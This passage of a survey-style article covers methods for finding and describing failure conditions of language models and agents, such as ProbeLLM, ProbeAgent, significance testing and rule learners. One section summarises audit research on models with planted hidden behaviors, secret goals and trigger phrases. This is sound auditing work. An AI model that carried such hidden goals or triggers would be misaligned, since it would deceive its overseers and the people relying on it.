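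Arif, Hartung and colleagues (2026), in *TESTNAV*, measured how many disturbances the worst realistic failures involve. They ran all 1,296 combinations of four disturbances on each of four benchmarks for images, language and code. They selected the combinations that no other combination could beat on both damage to the model's performance and similarity to the original inputs. These involved from one to four disturbances, so an engineer who tests only pairs can miss some of them. Their search program, TestNav, had to test between 36% and 89% of all combinations to find these failures, depending on the benchmark and the measure of similarity, so at the upper end it saves little testing.

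## Failure rules for language models and agents

Unlike a simulator, text has no fixed list of settings. An engineer could describe an email by its length, its tone, the order of its dates or the number of tools an agent needs to answer it, and any of these might be related to the failures. Many recent studies therefore skip the feature list and have a second language model describe in a sentence what the failures have in common. Such a sentence can express almost any condition, but it's harder to test than a formula because two readers may apply it differently.

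Text failures are also less repeatable. Prejzner (2026), in *Quantization Thresholds Replicate, Failure Modes Do Not*, tested three small language models as agents that had to call weather tools and combine the results. Even with sampling randomness switched off, the raw outputs differed in 80 of 180 pairs of tasks with identical prompts, possibly because of tiny rounding differences on the graphics processor.

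### How ProbeLLM finds and describes failures

*PROBELLM* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) presents a program that writes new test questions for a language model, collects the ones the model gets wrong and describes what they share. The program starts with a few failures on an existing benchmark and builds on them in two ways. A "macro" step uses another model to write a question on a topic unlike those tried so far. A "micro" step makes a small change to an earlier question, such as replacing a name.

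ProbeLLM keeps a tree of questions for each kind of step. To decide which question to build on next, it moves down a tree and picks the branch with the highest value of

failure rate + β × √(ln N / n)

where the failure rate is the share of new questions in that branch that the tested model got wrong, n is the number of new questions in the branch, and N is the number in its parent branch. The first part favors branches with many failures, and the second favors branches the program has hardly explored. The constant β sets the balance. The model that writes the questions can use web search and Python to work out reference answers, and a judge model compares the tested model's answers with these.

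The program then groups the failures. A language model describes how each wrong answer differs from the reference answer, and an embedding model turns the question and this description into a list of numbers. Including the description helps group questions that fail in the same way, not just questions on the same topic. The clustering algorithm HDBSCAN then finds dense groups and leaves out isolated failures.

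For each group of failures, ProbeLLM picks a few near the center and a few near the edge. It pairs each edge failure with the closest question that the model got right. A language model then writes a description from the central failures and the pairs. For very small groups, ProbeLLM skips the pairs and shows only the failures, so an engineer with three failures might get a description that uses no passing cases.

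#### Results and human ratings

Huang and colleagues ran 100 searches on each of five benchmarks for 12 models. The models got 31 to 90% of the new questions wrong, depending on the model and the benchmark. The search looks for hard questions, so these aren't failure rates in ordinary use. For Llama 3.1 8B, failures on the original benchmarks formed 4 groups averaging 60 failures, while the failures ProbeLLM found formed 19 groups averaging 13. Across the five models with reported figures, 32 to 51% of the failures belonged to no group and so got no description.

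Five annotators with backgrounds in computer science checked the results. When they saw four failures from one group and one from another, they picked out the odd one 93% of the time. They rated the descriptions between 4.3 and 4.5 out of 5 for faithfulness, specificity and usefulness. They agreed with every judge decision they reviewed, but accepted only 93.6% of the reference answers as correct. GPT-5.2 missed 29% of its questions. If the other 6.4% of reference answers were wrong, and the same share were wrong for GPT-5.2's questions, bad references could account for up to about a fifth of its failures.

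The ratings don't measure precision. The annotators compared each description only with failures from the group it came from, so they couldn't tell how many passing questions it also fitted. A description such as "gets the day wrong when the email mentions a date" would be faithful to the calendar failures but also match 400 passing emails.

Huang and colleagues assume that each question close to a known failure fails with probability at least p, and prove that testing n new questions near it will reveal another failure with probability at least 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. But in the proof they count a pattern as identified once the search finds that second failure, which gives little information about where the pattern ends.

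#### Passing cases as hints

In a version-space search, one passing email eliminates every rule that fires on it. In ProbeLLM, a passing question only guides the model that writes the description, and the model can still write a description that fits that question.

However, the pairs are good hints. A random passing email usually differs from a failing one in dozens of ways, so it does little to show which difference matters. If the closest passing email differs only in its time zone, the pair identifies the cause. But ProbeLLM measures closeness by the embedding, so its pairs may still differ in several ways.

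An engineer can have a model write a description from pairs of similar failing and passing emails, turn that description into a yes/no question, and count the false alarms among her 1,000 passing emails.

### Testing descriptions on separate data

*ProbeAgent* (2026) tests its descriptions of agent failures on held-out failures. It writes the descriptions from 75% of 1,244 failures and has a model assign the other 25% to them. A second judge then compares each assigned failure with the first member of its group. The two judges agreed on 88.5% of the assignments. This figure excludes failures that fitted no description. It also doesn't show how often an agent fails on inputs that match a description, because every case was a failure.

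A description may also stop applying when the system changes. *ProbeAgent* found a shared failure group in just 4 of the 9 pairs of agents that differed only in model version or in the software around the model, compared with 26 of the 181 other pairs. These counts come from separate searches, which may have missed some shared groups.

*Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (2026) describes a stricter procedure for comparing two versions of a model. A language model typically reads 20 pairs of responses and writes a sentence about how they differ. Another model scores how well the sentence fits each response in a separate set. A Mann–Whitney test checks whether one version's responses tend to score higher. The Benjamini–Hochberg correction limits the expected share of false findings among the accepted sentences to 5%.

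The same test can work with very few failures. Suppose the engineer shows a model two of her failing emails and gets one description. She then uses it to score the third failing email and 1,000 passing emails, none of which the model has seen. If the third failure scores higher than every passing email, the p-value is 1/1,001, or about 0.001. If ten passing emails score at least as high, it is 11/1,001, or about 0.01. She can try only a few descriptions before the correction for multiple tests makes the result insignificant, and the test won't work if the third failure has a different cause from the first two.

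Some studies use a much weaker standard. Jiang and colleagues compare sets of texts by having a judge model check each text for a proposed property. They accept the difference if the property is more than one percentage point more common in one set. If each set had 1,000 texts and half of the texts had the property, chance alone would produce such a difference in the predicted direction about a third of the time.

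### Explicit conditions for text and agents

Several studies allow an engineer to write the condition as a short rule and count how often it holds. The table gives the precision of some of these conditions, calculated from the published results:

| Condition | Matching cases | Share that failed | Share that failed overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| The feature marks a position in whitespace | 37 | 57% | 12% |
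| The feature marks a digit in a formatted number | 47 | 40% | 12% |
| The instruction opposes the model's default (Claude Opus 4.7) | not listed separately | 21% | 14% |
| The 11B model is stored at 2 bits per weight | 67 | 96% | 39% |
| The task is an English chain with three different tools (7B model) | 6 | 100% | 55% |

The first two rows come from *Towards interpreting any residual stream direction by scaling activation inversion* (2026), which studies a method for generating text that activates a given feature, meaning a direction in a language model's activations. The method failed on about 230 of 1,998 features. A third tag, for features that respond to repeated sequences, had a precision of 41%. Joining the three tags with "or" gives a rule with about 45% precision that covers a quarter of the failures. Tagging features by the token on which they are most active did not help. Features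 that peaked on punctuation, digits or whitespace failed 10.6% of the time, compared with 11.7% for the others (Fisher p = 0.61).

The third row comes from *Harness-IF* (Huang, Que and colleagues, 2026), which scored coding agents on 256 instructions. It identified the instructions that oppose a model's defaults by running tasks without the instruction where possible, and by using hand-assigned labels otherwise. All 12 models did worse on these instructions, by 3.6 to 7.4 percentage points, but the precision is 21%, so this is a slice and not a rule. A judge model took part in 86.8% of the verdicts, so its errors could affect the result.

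The last two rows come from Prejzner's weather agents. Quantization stores a model's weights with fewer bits, and all three models broke down when the weights went from 3 bits to 2. At 2 bits, the 7B model failed 85% of tasks and the third model, PLLuM, failed 99%. The condition held for all three models, which is better evidence for the rule than its precision on one model.

The three-tool condition is closer to the engineer's problem, because the six cases contain only three distinct prompts. Prejzner read the raw outputs and saw that the model wrote the third tool's name in the wrong field. A small program that repaired this mistake turned five of the six failures into passes. Three prompts are too few to establish a rule's precision, but the repair is strong evidence about the cause.

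#### Features inside the model

*Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) searches for signs of failure in the activations of GPT-2 small, an old and very small model, on a task that requires choosing the right name to complete a sentence. With five-fold cross-validation, one sparse-autoencoder feature reached an area under the ROC curve of 0.839. The best 100 features reached 0.927, no better than the model's raw activations at 0.929. A single named feature is much easier to read than either, but its precision could still be very low for a rare failure, because at 0.839 about 160 of 1,000 passing prompts would score higher than a typical failing one.

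#### Retrieved sources and agent settings

When a language model answers from retrieved documents, the presence of each document is a natural yes/no feature. *Rule-Based Explanations for Retrieval-Augmented LLM Systems* (2025) learns rules about which documents are enough to produce an answer and what happens when some are missing. On questions that should need two known documents, nearly all the rules about missing documents were correct. Rules about sufficient documents were less reliable, partly because supposedly irrelevant documents sometimes contained the answer.

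Combinatorial testing also works for prompts and agent settings, but its guarantee depends on how the tester divides them into factors. *M³-Test* (2026) makes this point about models that answer questions about images. Suppose there are three kinds of image change and three kinds of wording change, each at four levels. If the tester treats the 12 image variants and 12 wording variants as two factors, covering every pair takes 144 tests. If she treats the kind and level of each change as separate factors, 16 tests cover every pair, but they can miss a failure that occurs only with strong blur and a particular rewording.

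One passing run can rule out many possible causes of a failure. *Absorbing State Phase Transitions in Multi-Agent Search* (2026) uses a program with 12 settings that fails on a hidden combination of their values, so each passing run rules out 66 pairs and 220 triples of values.

### Recovering planted conditions

Researchers can score a description more reliably if they planted the condition themselves. *AuditBench* (2026) provides language models that have hidden behaviors planted in them for this purpose. A judge model accepts a description only if it strongly implies the planted behavior, so it rejects "the model is biased."

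*Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026) had an auditor model describe the hidden behavior of 14 such models from a few of their answers. With three answers, the description was exact or partly right in 38% of attempts. The rate was 78% for copies trained on the original models' outputs. This comparison favors the copies, because the researchers chose the version of each copy whose answers most often acknowledged the true behavior.

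The auditor also reported behaviors that weren't there. When it was given 50 answers that an ordinary Llama model produced under a prompt forbidding it to deny having a goal, the auditor correctly reported no hidden behavior in only 8% of attempts. It usually described a goal of maximizing user engagement instead. Under two other prompts, it correctly found nothing in about half of its attempts. An engineer who asks a model what three failures have in common may therefore get an answer even if the failures are unrelated.

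The planted condition isn't always a reliable standard for judging rules either. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) tested 13 *AuditBench* models on prompts meant to trigger their planted behavior. Only seven showed it more than half the time and clearly more often than an ordinary model. For the other six, a rule that described the trigger perfectly could still appear to predict failures poorly.

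Scores for partial recovery can also be too high. In one task from *ContextBench* (2025), a method that finds one word of a three-word trigger gets a third of the credit. This is a reasonable way to measure progress towards a password, but a failure rule that is missing a literal may be useless.

Detecting a planted fault is easier than identifying the conditions that trigger it. *Mining Workflow Graphs for Black-Box Boundary Testing of Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) planted bugs in the prompts of 32 agents and the tools of 29 others. On average, its tests exposed 28 of the prompt bugs and 17 of the tool bugs. After a test fails, the engineer still has to work out when the fault occurs.

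Known conditions can also come from tags. *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right* (2025) found groups of tagged questions on which models have high error rates, then used these groups to test methods that describe failures automatically. One method shows GPT-4o only the failures, and another asks it how the failures differ from the passes.

*LLMs model how humans induce logically structured rules* (2025) compares a language model with a Bayesian rule learner at inferring a hidden logical rule from labeled objects. The language model found an equivalent rule in 44.1% of cases, while the Bayesian learner found one in 82.4%. The language model's rules also tended to combine many more features. Examples in *Why Large Language Models Fail at Tabular Prediction* (2026) show that a model can classify cases correctly and still state the wrong rule.

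### Agreeing on the failure but not the reason

In *Agreeing on the Answer but Not the Reason*, Beesetty (2026) tried to measure how often language models notice a detail in a math problem and then drop or misuse it. A judge model, Claude Sonnet 5, read answers from 12 models in 11 languages and looked for signs of this and other kinds of error. At first, this error seemed to be the most common one in every model.

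But half of the 1,546 failures had evidence for more than one kind, and the program assigned each to the first kind that matched. When Beesetty swapped the order of two tests, the most common kind changed for 11 of the 12 models. Across all possible orders, the share of failures attributed to a dropped detail ranged from 26% to 76%.

Native speakers then reviewed 179 answers. Beesetty measured their agreement with the judge model using Cohen's κ, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. It was 0.932 on whether an answer was correct, but only 0.093 on whether the answering model had dropped a detail.

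People could apply the category fairly consistently, as a second group of native speakers agreed with the first at a κ of 0.659. When Beesetty gave the judge model the same instructions as the human reviewers, its agreement with the second group rose from 0.147 to 0.636. The original prompt had used a broader definition and a different answer format. An engineer who uses a model to label causes should test the exact prompt against two people, because with only one, the engineer can't tell whether disagreement comes from the prompt or the category.

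The disagreements also exposed a mistake in the benchmark. One problem depends on some puppies having spots, but the Bengali and Chinese translations left the spots out. The reference answer was 89%, while the translated text supported 11%, and all 12 models failed both versions of the problem in both languages. The judge model attributed 27 of the 32 reviewed failures to a dropped detail, while the two groups of people did so for 4 and 8. A formal rule such as "puppy problem AND (Bengali OR Chinese)" would have had 100% precision on this benchmark. It would have led the engineer to the faulty translations without identifying the missing spots.

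Labels from a fixed program can be just as arbitrary. Prejzner sorted agent failures with code that checked first for a wrong final answer, then for formatting errors, then for tool-use errors. Of PLLuM's 140 failures, only 39 matched a single category, and reversing the order of the checks would relabel the other 101 (72%). If an engineer used such labels to sort failures into terms before learning a rule, the grouping could depend on that order. She would do better to keep every label that applies and let the rule learner try different groupings.

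### Letting a model propose and a rule learner choose

The case for free text is that rules built from a prewritten list of features can only use features someone thought of in advance. Such a list probably wouldn't include "a third tool comes up", but a person or a model can notice it in the outputs.

The advantage of a formal rule over free text is that an engineer can count the possible rules and apply the chosen one the same way every time. Free text allows too many possible rules for a useful guarantee. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, there are 10⁶⁰ possible sequences of 15 words. Even if a fixed judge applied every one consistently, the Occam bound with 3 failures and 1,000 passes would guarantee a precision of only about 2%, assuming complete recall. A formal rule can still be applied inconsistently if a language model assigns the tags it uses. Beesetty's judge agreed with itself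 at a κ of only 0.197 when the prompt changed.

The two approaches can work together:

1. Before anyone reads the failures, a language model reads a description of the assistant's task and proposes yes/no questions about the emails.
2. A model or ordinary code answers every question for every email, with the model and the wording fixed.
3. A rule learner lists the short formulas over these answers that fit the data.
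4. The engineer tests the surviving formulas on fresh emails.

With 40 yes/no questions, there are 3,120 possible rules that each require particular answers to two of the questions. A rule that matched all 3 failures and none of 1,000 passes would have a p-value of about 0.00002 after correction for the number of possible rules. Its certified precision with complete recall would be 21%, ten times the figure for free-text rules. These figures apply only if the model proposes its questions without seeing the failures.

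No one seems to have published a test of this whole combination on a handful of real failures from a language model. GH-ESD came close for images, but it selected single sentences and needed many errors. *RIMRULE* (2026) has a model compare an agent's failed run with a correct one and write an if-then rule to prevent the mistake. It keeps the rule only if adding it to the prompt improves the agent's performance on the same query. This shows whether the rule helps in that one case, but not when the agent will fail.

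*Intercepting the Kangaroo* (2026) tests a similar division of labor on an artificial task in which a learner works out the meanings of invented words. When no rule in the learner's original class fits, a language model proposes up to five new ones, such as clauses joined by "and" or by "or". A program discards any that contradict an earlier observation and tests the rest on four new cases. In all 30 runs without the language model, the learner failed to find the meanings of two words, but it never settled on a wrong meaning for either.

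Four new cases are a weak test of a failure rule. Predicting all four correctly certifies only that the rule's accuracy is at least 47%, or at least 32% if there are five candidate rules.
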